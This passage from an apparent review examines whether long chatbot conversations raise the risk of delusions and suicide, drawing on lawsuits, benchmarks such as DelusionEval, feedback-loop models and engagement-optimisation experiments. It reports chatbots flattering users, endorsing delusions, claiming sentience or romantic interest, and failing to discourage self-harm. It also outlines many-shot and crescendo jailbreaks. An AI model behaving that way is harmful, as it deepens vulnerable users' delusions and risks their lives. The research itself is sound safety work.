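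Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. The company had not filed a defence by March 2026, but it called his experience heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. Brooks now works for the Human Line Project, which supplied all 185 reports to Morrin and colleagues and helped Moore and colleagues find participants. Brooks's case and the two studies are therefore not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

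### Lawsuits over deaths

Tech Justice Law Project and another legal group filed seven cases on the same day, including the Brooks case. Four concern people who died by suicide after lengthy interactions with ChatGPT, according to The Logic. "Lengthy" could mean a single session lasting a night or use over a year. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, Fortune (2025) reported.

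The families in the best-known cases mostly describe a relationship that changed over time. Adam Raine, who was 16, first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it about his life, according to his parents' complaint as summarised in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how models respond to delusions and distress, lists his case as one of alleged escalation over months. It also lists a suit over the death of a 14-year-old boy, whose mother alleges that he had become dependent on Character.AI. The mother of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, describes ChatGPT turning from a useful resource into a friend and then an unlicensed therapist (CBS News, *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*).

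These reports allege a growing attachment, which fits the build-up account better than the idea that one long session caused a death. But the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote, and a family may see a steady progression in hindsight that was less clear at the time. There is much better evidence that these people died and had used chatbots than there is about how their use developed or whether it contributed to their deaths. Suicide usually has several causes, and a transcript records only what someone chose to type.

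Jacob Irwin's suit alleges a sudden burst of use rather than a steady increase over years. Tech Justice Law Project (2025) describes him as sending only 10 to 20 messages a day, all about work, until at least March 2025. Wong, in *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, reports the allegation that ChatGPT later answered 1,460 messages from him within 48 hours, while he was manic. That is about one message every two minutes on average, including any time he slept. It is the clearest allegation of nearly continuous use in any of these cases, but mania makes people talk more and sleep less, so the messages may have been a symptom.

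Brooks's lawyers allege that users' risk of delusions appears to be correlated with the length of "continuous, uninterrupted exposure", but they cite no study for this. In the same paragraph, they say delusions begin anywhere from a few days to several months after a person starts using a chatbot.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project had recorded almost 300 cases of delusional spirals by early 2026, and that serious cases have been linked to at least 14 deaths. These counts justify investigating the problem, but they don't measure the death rate, and a link in a news report or lawsuit doesn't establish that a chatbot caused the death.

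### What cases without a comparison group can show

A collection of cases can show that something happens, suggest how it happens, and refute sweeping claims. If Brooks's history is accurate, his case refutes the claims that only people with a previous mental illness are at risk and that a delusion always takes months to form.

To show that long sessions are dangerous, researchers would also need to know how common such sessions are among people who were not harmed. If 40% of harmed users had talked to a chatbot all night, and so had 40% of unharmed users who used chatbots just as much, there would be no evidence that all-night sessions raise the risk of harm.

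At least 22.7% of the people in the 185 reports used chatbots intensively, whereas fewer than 10% of the companion users in the MIT Media Lab survey had sessions of an hour or more. Extreme use therefore seems more common among people who report harm. But the comparison is rough, because the two groups differ in many other ways and the people in the reports were recruited because they had been harmed.

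Heavy use would also be more common among harmed people if every message carried the same risk. If each message had a one in 100,000 chance of leading to harm, someone who exchanged 5,000 messages would have about a 5% chance of being harmed, and the heaviest user in the log study would have about a 70% chance.

The illness may also cause the long sessions. Someone who believes they have discovered a threat to the world's banks has an urgent reason to stay up chatting. *Lost in Delusion* includes a 41-year-old man who developed delusions after prolonged use of AI at work. He was also sleeping very little, was taking hormones or steroids, and had a history of drug-induced psychosis. We can't tell from a single case like this how much the chatbot contributed.

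*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) accepts that nobody has proved a causal link. It says that most reported cases began with harmless everyday use, and that the chatbot gradually came to affirm and amplify unusual beliefs. In some cases, people used the chatbot more and more and slept less as a result. Long nights of use could do harm through this lost sleep, but the lost sleep could also be an early sign of an illness that had already begun.

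These cases are poor evidence that a single long sitting is enough to cause serious harm. The lawsuits over deaths mostly suggest months of growing attachment. Brooks's case, and Irwin's as alleged, suggest a third pattern, in which someone uses a chatbot uneventfully for a long time and then becomes absorbed in it for days or weeks. During those days or weeks, session length, daily hours and cumulative use increase together, so it is very hard to tell which of them matters.

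Researchers could use the logs that have timestamps to compare each person's sessions in the week before their first delusional message with their sessions in earlier, uneventful weeks. Because this compares each person with themselves, stable differences between people, such as long-standing loneliness or a previous diagnosis, could not explain the result. If sessions lengthened only after the first delusional message, the longer sessions could not have caused the delusion, though they might have made it worse.

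## Tests that lengthen the conversation

In chat logs, other factors increase along with the length of a conversation. Researchers who test a model directly can separate length from these factors because they choose the model's input. Such tests can show whether a chatbot's safeguards weaken as the conversation grows, but not how its replies affect a person.

Most tests have been too short to show whether harms concentrate in long conversations. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, report that earlier multi-turn studies typically used 8 to 20 turns. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika itself with simulated users, but capped each scenario at 15 turns. By contrast, one conversation in the harmed users' logs had 1,542 messages.

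### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval*, which Moore and colleagues published in August 2026, takes its 589 conversation histories from logs the team had already studied. The researchers cut the logs into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages. If a window contains ten messages from the user and ten replies from the original chatbot, the model under test starts by replying to the user's first message. GPT-5.1 scores that reply, and the researchers leave it out of the conversation. The tested model then receives the user's first message, the original chatbot's reply, and the user's second message. This continues until the tested model has answered all ten messages without ever seeing its own replies.

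Every model answers the same messages, so the results are easy to compare. But each model has to continue a conversation that another chatbot has already led astray. A more cautious model might have questioned the user's idea in its first reply, and the user might have calmed down or left. The test therefore measures how a model responds once a conversation has gone wrong, not how likely the model is to let that happen. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some models might never reach such a point in a typical conversation.

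The scoring covers 16 behaviours in five groups. Five behaviours are sycophantic, such as giving the user's ideas grand significance. Four are delusional, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, and three concern the relationship, such as expressing romantic interest. The last two groups cover facilitating self-harm or violence and discouraging it. Some of the behaviours are not harmful. For example, one model received the maximum score for positive affirmation, which is classed as sycophantic, because it congratulated someone on 30 days of sobriety.

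The researchers looked for windows in which the original chatbot had shown a behaviour unusually often, which makes the original chatbots look worse than they usually were. About 64% of the original replies came from GPT-4o, and the original transcripts scored 86.2% for delusional behaviour. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, it scored 50.3%. Some of that drop is expected when researchers select a chatbot's worst moments and then ask for new replies. The original product may also have had hidden instructions or memories of earlier chats that the test leaves out. GPT-4o's second score is therefore a fairer baseline for newer models than the score of the original transcripts.

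### Adding 350 earlier messages

Moore and colleagues tested the effect of length on one model, GPT-5.4, by placing up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation in front of each window. Adding 350 messages raised the rate of failures to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%, as noted earlier.

This is the study's best-known result, but the two figures cover different sets of windows. The 30.0% is the failure rate across all the self-harm windows, without any extra messages. The 41.1% includes only windows that had at least 350 earlier messages to add, because the researchers dropped the rest. Those windows come from longer conversations, and perhaps from people in deeper trouble, which could raise the failure rate even if the extra messages had no effect. The self-harm windows also came from only six people.

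Comparing the same windows with and without extra messages would solve this problem. The researchers made this comparison for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

"Failing to discourage" is also a broad category. The scoring formula counts the reply to every user message in a window, so some failures may be replies to messages that did not mention self-harm. In the main test, which did not include the extra history, GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm. It failed only by not discouraging it, which can still be serious when someone is suicidal.

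The researchers also tried to find out whether length matters in its own right or only because a longer history contains more bad replies for the model to copy. They fitted this equation:

chance of the behaviour = α + β₁(N/100) + β₂(p/0.1) + error

N is the number of extra messages, and p is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed the same behaviour. β₁ is therefore the effect of another 100 messages with p held constant. Those messages raised relationship behaviour by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. The effects on sycophancy and on facilitating harm were not distinguishable from zero.

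GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies in the main test. If the linear trend holds, 350 extra messages would add 14 percentage points and bring the rate to almost 30%. The late-rise account predicts a large increase like this when the cause lies in the model.

The equation does not rule out copying, however, because p is a share, not a count. Suppose that 5 of a chatbot's 10 earlier replies endorsed a delusion in one history, and 50 of 100 in another. The share is 50% in both, but the longer history contains ten times as many examples. If a model copies more readily when it has more examples, the difference will appear in the equation as an effect of length. Real conversations may also become more intense as they go on, in ways that the 16 behaviours do not capture.

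The test may also understate the effect, because the researchers favoured windows that made sense without the earlier conversation. Extra history probably matters more for a message such as "so should I do it tonight?", which means little on its own.

The experiment measures the length of the conversation history, not of the session, so the 350 extra messages might have taken one night or three weeks. Someone who spends six hours in short new threads would largely avoid the problem, unless the chatbot keeps memories from one thread to the next.

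Length also accounts for only part of the failures. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies when the history was at most 20 messages long. Even if we take the rise to 41.1% in longer histories at face value, the rate in short histories was already nearly three-quarters as high.

### Differences between models

The choice of model makes more difference than 350 extra messages. The table shows the percentage of replies in which some of the tested models displayed each of three of the behaviours in the main test.

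| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
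| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.4 was much safer than GPT-4o on all three measures, but newer models were not always safer than older ones. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed them much less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but expressed romantic interest just as often. Bigger models were not reliably safer either, and giving a model more time to reason before replying made little difference.

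Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, has low scores for both harmful behaviours in the table. But it discouraged self-harm in fewer than 6% of its replies, so a model can avoid flattering people and still give them very little help.

The researchers tested longer histories only on GPT-5.4, which was among the safest models in the main test. A model that already endorses most delusions has less room to get worse, while a moderately safe one might deteriorate faster than GPT-5.4. These results also date quickly, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, found that one model's behaviour reversed completely between two tests two months apart, even though its name hadn't changed.

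### One script over 30 days

For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages from a fictional man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and sent them to 15 models, one a day. The conversation begins harmlessly, with the man asking on day 1 whether companies might be tracking his data. On day 3 he has slept badly and keeps thinking about being watched through his devices. By day 10 he suspects someone is targeting him personally, and from day 21 he begins to think the chatbot itself is special. On the last day he asks whether it is his ally.

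Four trained psychology students rated every reply on a scale from 1 to 4, and the researchers used the median rating. A reply scored 1 if it treated the man's worries only as questions about technology, 3 if it began to describe them in clinical terms, and 4 if the clinical view had become stable and dominant. The four trajectories the researchers describe leave out two models that recognised the problem within a week and kept recognising it.

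| Trajectory | Models | First clinical description |
|---|---|---|
| Premature medicalisation and disengagement | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 |
| Outside the four trajectories | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Days 5 and 6 |
| Recognition without safeguarding | GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Days 7 and 14 |
| Delayed and unstable recognition | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 |
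| Joining in with the delusion | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never |

Models that recognised a crisis did not always give protective advice. GPT-5.1 Instant described the man's state in stable clinical terms from day 21. Both versions of GPT-5.1 offered him a lot of emotional support, but neither ever advised him to spend less time with the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that advice on 28 of the 30 days.

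It is debatable whether Haiku's early alarm was a success, since plenty of people sleep badly and worry that their phones are listening to them. Sterna and colleagues consider the response premature because it came before the chatbot had tried to explain or test the man's worries. They had no matching script for a worried but healthy person, so we do not know how many false alarms the quickest models would raise.

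The replies from the four models that never identified the problem still changed over the month. As the man got worse, they offered less factual information about technology and more emotional support. Each reply might have seemed kind, but together they comforted him without addressing his delusion.

This experiment is weak evidence about the effect of length because the messages also become more alarming as the conversation grows. The timing suggests that content mattered more than length. Of the 11 models that described the man's state clinically, six first did so between days 21 and 26, just after he had started asking whether the chatbot was special. Length alone would not explain why they changed at that point.

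*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an earlier test of how chatbots reinforce delusions, has the same weakness. It ties each stage of a delusion to particular turns. The user's first delusional ideas appear in turns 4 to 6 and the beliefs harden in turns 7 to 9, so any change in a chatbot's replies could be a response to the later stage or to the longer conversation.

The "30 days" are also easy to misread, because each model received only 30 messages from the user, which someone could send in an hour. The study provides little evidence about what happens after hundreds of messages, and it ran the script only once for each model.

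### The same question after 0, 50 and 116 turns

Nicholls and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the conversation history by keeping the final message the same and changing only what came before it. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a long conversation with GPT-5 Instant. Lee begins with philosophical questions about whether reality is a simulation. After 50 turns, he and the chatbot are interpreting his odd perceptions together. By the end of the conversation, at 116 turns, the chatbot has taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee thinks he can edit reality.

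The researchers then gave five models a set of test messages, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns, or all of it. Each message tested for a particular failure. According to 404 Media, these failures included returning the user's romantic feelings and agreeing that his reflection was an evil being. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety.

GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave risky replies, which tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave much safer replies, and the longer history led to stronger attempts to help. These two models often drew on the relationship Lee had formed with the chatbot. For example, they took responsibility for earlier replies that had misled him, so that a change of tone would not feel like a betrayal.

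A longer history could make a chatbot's replies safer because it gives the model more evidence that the user is ill. A strange remark about a mirror may be a joke or the start of a short story, but after 116 turns about a false reality, it is much more likely to be a symptom. A longer history also gives the model more bad replies to copy, which can make its next reply less safe.

Safeguards therefore do not have to weaken as a conversation grows. A short test could make a risky model look safer than it is, or a safe model look less safe than it is. But the study used a single invented conversation, and the tested models had written none of the replies in it. The researchers also deliberately used the original 2024 version of GPT-4o rather than the more sycophantic 2025 version.

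The final message stayed the same, but the 116-turn history is more than twice as long as the 50-turn history and also much more delusional. To separate the effects of length and delusional content, researchers could put the same test message after four histories: short and harmless, long and harmless, short and delusional, and long and delusional. If replies were worse after the long harmless history than after the short harmless one, length itself would be the likely cause. None of the tests described here does this in full, although the equation in *DelusionEval* is a partial substitute.

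### Simulated users who can change

The tests so far fixed the user's messages in advance. Real people react to what a chatbot tells them, so a slightly bad reply can make their next message worse. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) studied this feedback with simulated users. For each simulated user, they gave GPT-5-nano, a small model, five Reddit posts by a real person and told it to continue in that person's style. Some of these people had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia or hearing voices. The others wrote about topics such as cooking and engineering and did not take part in mental health forums.

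Each simulated user talked to GPT-5, a Llama model or a Qwen model for 34 turns. A classifier scored the language from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled posts from the first set of forums. The score rose during conversations with users from those forums and averaged about 0.74. For the other users it fell slightly and averaged about 0.37. The pattern was the same in conversations of 20 and 50 turns.

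The rise was steepest when users doubted that the world was real. The chatbots often discussed this as an interesting question, saying, for example, that "some philosophers have proposed simulation theories". That would be a fair answer to a philosophy student, but it could easily encourage someone who already suspects their family is fake.

The difference between the two kinds of user suggests that long conversations are not harmful for every user, but it does not by itself show that the chatbots caused the rise. A model told to imitate a frightened person may become increasingly like its examples, whatever replies it gets. Shimgekar and colleagues also acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting favourite topics instead of delusional thinking.

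A further experiment gives better evidence that the replies mattered. The researchers told the chatbot the user's current score at each turn and changed nothing else. The scores then fell during the conversation instead of rising. In this simulation, more careful replies were enough to reverse the trend without shortening the conversation. A real person might not respond like GPT-5-nano, which simulated the user.

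Evidence from conversations spread over several weeks is more mixed. *When Chatbots Accommodate* audited how companions respond to vulnerable people and examined four weeks of conversations with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. It found that "corrective friction", or pushing back against the user, rose each week, from 2.9% to 6.0%. The chatbot also asked fewer probing questions. The mix of conversations stayed stable, so a change of subject does not seem to explain this, although people may have confided more deeply in later weeks. Even 6.0% is low, but pushback would have fallen if the chatbot had drifted steadily towards agreement.

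### Why a longer history might change the replies

A model can process only as much of a conversation as fits in its context window. The first version of ChatGPT could process about 3,000 words, so it lost the beginning of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. Some models can now process more than a million tokens, or word fragments. Nicholls and colleagues argue that chatbot-related delusions could not have taken their present form without larger context windows.

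One possible cause of decline is that a model's original instructions lose influence. If a developer's instructions take up 300 tokens, they make up 30% of a 1,000-token conversation but only 1% of a 30,000-token one, the length of Lee's. Instructions could remain influential even at 1%, because a model does not weigh every word equally, but there is some evidence that repeating them helps. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested whether models keep their usual persona in long coding sessions. When the researchers inserted a short reminder that the model was an AI assistant, with an example of a plain reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned to its usual way of describing itself. The effect had not faded 20 exchanges later.

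Imitation is another likely cause, and the evidence for it is better. Models pick up patterns from the text they are given, so a user can show a model two example tables and get a third in the same format. The chatbot's own earlier replies also serve as examples. Research on "many-shot jailbreaking", which Nicholls and colleagues summarise, found that the more examples of forbidden behaviour a prompt contains, the more likely a model is to continue it. In a "crescendo" attack, someone starts with harmless questions and uses each reply to obtain a slightly worse one. A conversation with a person who is becoming delusional can escalate in the same way, even though the person is not trying to break the safeguards.

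The same mechanism could make a chatbot keep agreeing with the user. If it has already agreed 80 times, agreeing again fits the pattern better than objecting. This could plausibly explain conversations like Allan Brooks's, but *DelusionEval* gives it only partial support. Extra messages made GPT-5.4 more likely to express affection and show delusional behaviour, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. The model may already have agreed so often in short conversations that length added little.

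A long roleplay can also lead a chatbot to treat a dangerous message as fiction. Moore and colleagues examined the written reasoning of a large Qwen model as it replied to a woman who thought it was sentient. According to this reasoning, the model should not claim sentience in a scientific sense but could be "alive" within the story. The reply then addressed her as "my love" and referred to "the mission I was born for", without indicating that this was part of a story.

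*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looked for this drift inside three openly available models by measuring how closely their internal activity matched their usual assistant persona. Other models played the user in long conversations on different subjects. All three models moved away from the persona during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Llama was most stable when helping with writing, but Gemma drifted somewhat on writing too, probably because the simulated users had asked it for particular creative voices. The subject mattered more than it should if length alone caused the drift. People turn to companion chatbots for the same kind of emotional conversation that produced it.

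Drift can also happen quickly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which a Llama model talking to itself drifted significantly within eight rounds. An ordinary evening chat is longer than that, so it is misleading to think of safeguards as sound for the first few hours and unreliable only afterwards.

### What developers have said

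OpenAI described this problem a year before *DelusionEval* appeared. In its August 2025 post with the suicide hotline example, it acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. That October, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

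The 95% figure is not comparable with GPT-5.4's 41.1% failure rate. OpenAI measured whether replies met its own standards, while Moore and colleagues counted how often replies actively discouraged self-harm, so a reply could pass the first test and fail the second. The models and conversations were also different.

Anthropic has described a method called prefilling, in which testers give a model an existing conversation to continue. Nicholls and colleagues compare their own method to it. Prefilling has the same drawback as *DelusionEval*, since the model may have to continue from replies it didn't write, but it lets a developer test a very long conversation without waiting for anyone to have it.

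Outsiders can't easily tell how well any of these measures work. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a briefing for a workshop with AI companies and clinicians, reports that each company is developing its safeguards largely in isolation and that legal worries and competition limit what they share. According to the briefing, the industry has not agreed on questions such as how to make safeguards work across many turns.

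## What changes when the product adapts to the user

Games adapt to their players too. Mario Kart tends to give stronger items to drivers who have fallen behind, online shooters match people with opponents of similar skill, and many mobile games offer a bonus for logging in every day. These games adjust how hard or rewarding play is, while a companion chatbot adjusts what it tells people about their own lives, such as whether their theory works or whether their brother is right to worry about them. Unlike a difficulty level, these statements can be false, and people act on them after they close the app.

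Games and chatbots also often adjust in opposite directions. Difficulty adjustment and matchmaking give improving players tougher opponents, which keeps their share of wins near a target. A chatbot that mirrors its user endorses a belief more firmly when the user states it more firmly, and that may lead the user to state it more firmly still. None of the gaming studies tested for this kind of feedback loop. Daily bonuses are a closer parallel, since games and companion apps both try to bring people back, but a bonus involves no claim about the player's life.

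A chatbot's replies can adapt to a user through the current conversation, memory of earlier ones, or training on how people in general respond.

| Adaptation | What carries it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Within a conversation | The conversation history | A new thread |
| Across sessions | Saved memories or a profile of the user | Deleting the memories or switching them off |
| Across users | The model, or a filter that picks among its replies | A change by the developer |

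Adaptation within a conversation could make the risk per message rise during a session, as in the late-rise account. Memory could make it rise over months, as in the build-up account. Training on engagement or approval could raise it from the first message, in which case keeping sessions short would not lower it.

### A feedback loop within one conversation

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for such a loop in the logs of the 19 people who had experienced delusions. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. It labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as doing so. The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the chance of another.

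Influence can run along four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user's earlier messages to their later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier replies to its later ones. For each path, the statistical model keeps a running total, z, and updates it at every turn of the speaker on the receiving end:

z(t) = e^(−λ) × [z(t−1) + u(t)]

Here u(t) is the number of delusional messages that have arrived along the path since that speaker's previous turn. The decay rate λ sets how quickly old messages stop mattering. The chance that the chatbot's next reply endorses a delusion depends on a baseline, α, and on the totals for the two paths that lead to the chatbot, each multiplied by a strength, β:

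log-odds = α + β(user to chatbot) × z(user to chatbot) + β(chatbot to itself) × z(chatbot to itself)

An equation of the same form covers the user's messages. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The table gives the estimates for an average participant. The last column, calculated from β and λ, shows how much a single delusional message changes the odds at the receiving speaker's next turn.

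| Path | Strength β | Decay rate λ | Half-life in turns | Odds at the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | × 3.5 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | × 1.7 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | × 2.6 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | × 2.1 |

A delusional message from the user has the largest immediate effect, but more than three-quarters of it is gone by the chatbot's following reply. The chatbot's replies have a smaller immediate effect that lasts much longer. Across the logs as a whole, the strongest of the four paths of influence was from the chatbot's earlier replies to its later ones, which averaged 1.09 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.24 to 0.39 for the other three.

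The chatbot's influence on the user matters most for the question of harm, because without it the chatbot would only be echoing someone who was becoming delusional anyway. Mehta and colleagues compared their model with and without this influence. The model that included it fitted the data far better (χ² = 2988, with 3 degrees of freedom for the three added parameters), but with about 181,000 user messages, even a weak influence would pass this test easily. For an average participant, one delusional chatbot reply raises the chance that the next user message endorses a delusion from about 5% to about 8%.

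The chatbot's influence on itself accumulates faster. Suppose every reply endorses the delusion, and count the latest one's effect on the next reply as 1. The reply before it contributes e^(−0.27), or 0.76, the one before that 0.58, and so on. The sum approaches a limit of 1/(1 − e^(−0.27)), or about 4.2. After n replies it reaches 1 − e^(−0.27n) of that limit, which is 91% after nine replies.

The average participant's chatbot would endorse a delusion in about 7% of replies if nothing earlier had influenced it. One endorsement raises the chance for the next reply to 17%, nine in a row raise it to about 75%, and the ceiling is about 81%. These figures leave out anything the user contributes.

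If each exchange takes a minute or two, nine replies take between ten and twenty minutes. The loop therefore closes early in an evening's conversation, and after that, under the model, there is no reason to expect the third hour to be worse than the first. A longer conversation has more chances for a run of delusional replies to begin, but that would also be true if the risk were constant throughout.

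This result is partly due to the form of the model. Because influence decays exponentially, a reply from a hundred replies ago counts for almost nothing. If a chatbot convinces someone at nine o'clock that it is conscious, and this affects how they read everything it writes until three in the morning, the equations cannot represent it. They also reset every total to zero when a new thread begins, and they count turns instead of hours, so a reply the next morning has the same weight as one ten seconds later. There is some evidence of slower effects. In *DelusionEval*, adding hundreds of earlier messages changed GPT-5.4's replies, and influence that fades within a dozen replies would not explain that.

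The model could also overstate how much earlier messages influence later ones, because it accounts for differences between people but not between one person's conversations. If someone discussed a tax return in one conversation and whether the chatbot has a soul in another, delusional messages would cluster in the second, and the model would count at least part of that clustering as influence. The labelling could add to this problem, because the language model that judged each message was also given the three before it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the order of messages cannot prove cause. They rule out the experiment that would settle the question because it would require trying to make people delusional.

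### What carries over to the next conversation

A new thread clears the conversation history, but many chatbots store facts about the user and give them to the model in later threads. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how this affects a model's advice. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions, averaging 90 each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full history or a short memory profile based on it, asked for advice on personal conflicts, and scored whether the replies pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

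With a memory profile, uncritical agreement rose by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout, it rose by 25% with the full history but did not change significantly with the profile. Neither the history nor the profile significantly changed uncritical agreement in GPT-5.1.

For three of the five models, a summary of two weeks of conversation had a larger effect than the conversation itself. This weakens the case for treating a long history as the main danger. GPT-5.1's results suggest that developers can give a model memory without this side effect, although all five models are now old and the study covered few people.

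Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. They counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model went along with a claim it should have corrected or qualified. Placing a profile of the invented user directly before the message raised such agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation full of personal detail also raised it, even when the conversation belonged to a different invented user. A long analytical text with no personal detail lowered it slightly.

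That last result comes close to a test missing from the research on delusions, which would place a long but harmless history before the same message. Here, personal material made models more agreeable, but length alone did not. Jain and colleagues, however, found that Llama 4 Scout agreed 15% more after synthetic conversations that had nothing to do with the user. The newer study comes from Meta, which has its own chatbots. It also scored a single reply each time, so it does not show what happens as a model and a person respond to each other.

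Memory may also affect how attached people become. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. One woman said her Replika grew more endearing as it learned about her, until it "became more than a tool". Another was touched when her companion brought up a small detail she had mentioned days before, and took this as a sign that he cared.

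However, people can grow closer to a chatbot that doesn't remember earlier conversations. In the main study of *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either used no assigned AI or discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks. The researchers wiped the chat history after every conversation, but participants with the sycophantic chatbot still felt increasingly understood by it. Those with the neutral chatbot did too, to a lesser extent.

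Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so this study is better evidence of a build-up than the surveys of existing users. At least some of the build-up is in the person, so starting a new thread or deleting the chatbot's memory would not remove it. But only the feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks. Participants' moods after each conversation stayed flat or declined slightly. The sycophantic group became more willing than the others to take problems to the AI early on, and that difference then held steady.

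The sycophantic group also reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered this measure as exploratory. They suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. If they are right, measuring hours would miss this harm, because the sycophantic group spent just as much time with other people as the neutral group and did not talk to the chatbot for long stretches.

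### Training on what keeps people talking

Chai Research's 2023 experiments are still unusually informative about engagement optimisation, although the chatbot was primitive by today's standards. Irvine and colleagues used a second model to filter the chatbot's replies, without retraining the chatbot itself. The filter received only about the last 256 tokens of the conversation, so it could learn what held people's attention in general but very little about any one person.

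The researchers compared filters trained on different signals. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button for a new one, and a third combined the two. They tested each filter on a separate group of new users for 30 days, and the table shows the change compared with no filter.

| What the filter predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
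|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The filter that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing users back. Whether users accepted replies predicted whether they would still be there a month later better than conversation length did, perhaps because acceptance reflected the quality of the replies. A company that wants to retain users therefore has no strong reason to aim for very long sessions, and may do better with short, satisfying ones.

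OpenAI denies that it measures ChatGPT's success by time spent, but that denial does not cover return visits, which the company does track. A test based on conversation length would have shown almost no effect from Chai's second filter, even though the filter raised retention by a quarter. To check a developer's denial, outsiders would need to know which signals the company trains on.

Either kind of optimisation increases exposure. If returning users held as many conversations as before, Chai's combined filter would have produced about 52% more messages on day 30 (1.168 × 1.303 = 1.52), with more of the increase coming from higher retention than from longer conversations. If each message carried the same risk as before, harm would also rise by about 52%. Chai did not measure users' well-being, so the experiments can't show whether the extra conversation hurt or helped anyone.

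### Training on approval

Developers also train models on people's judgements of which reply is better. If people prefer flattery, this training could make a model sycophantic without anyone intending it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that models flatter users and that people prefer the flattery. Across 11 models, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer 51% of the time on stories in which a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

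In the study's most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who got a critical version, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to consult it again.

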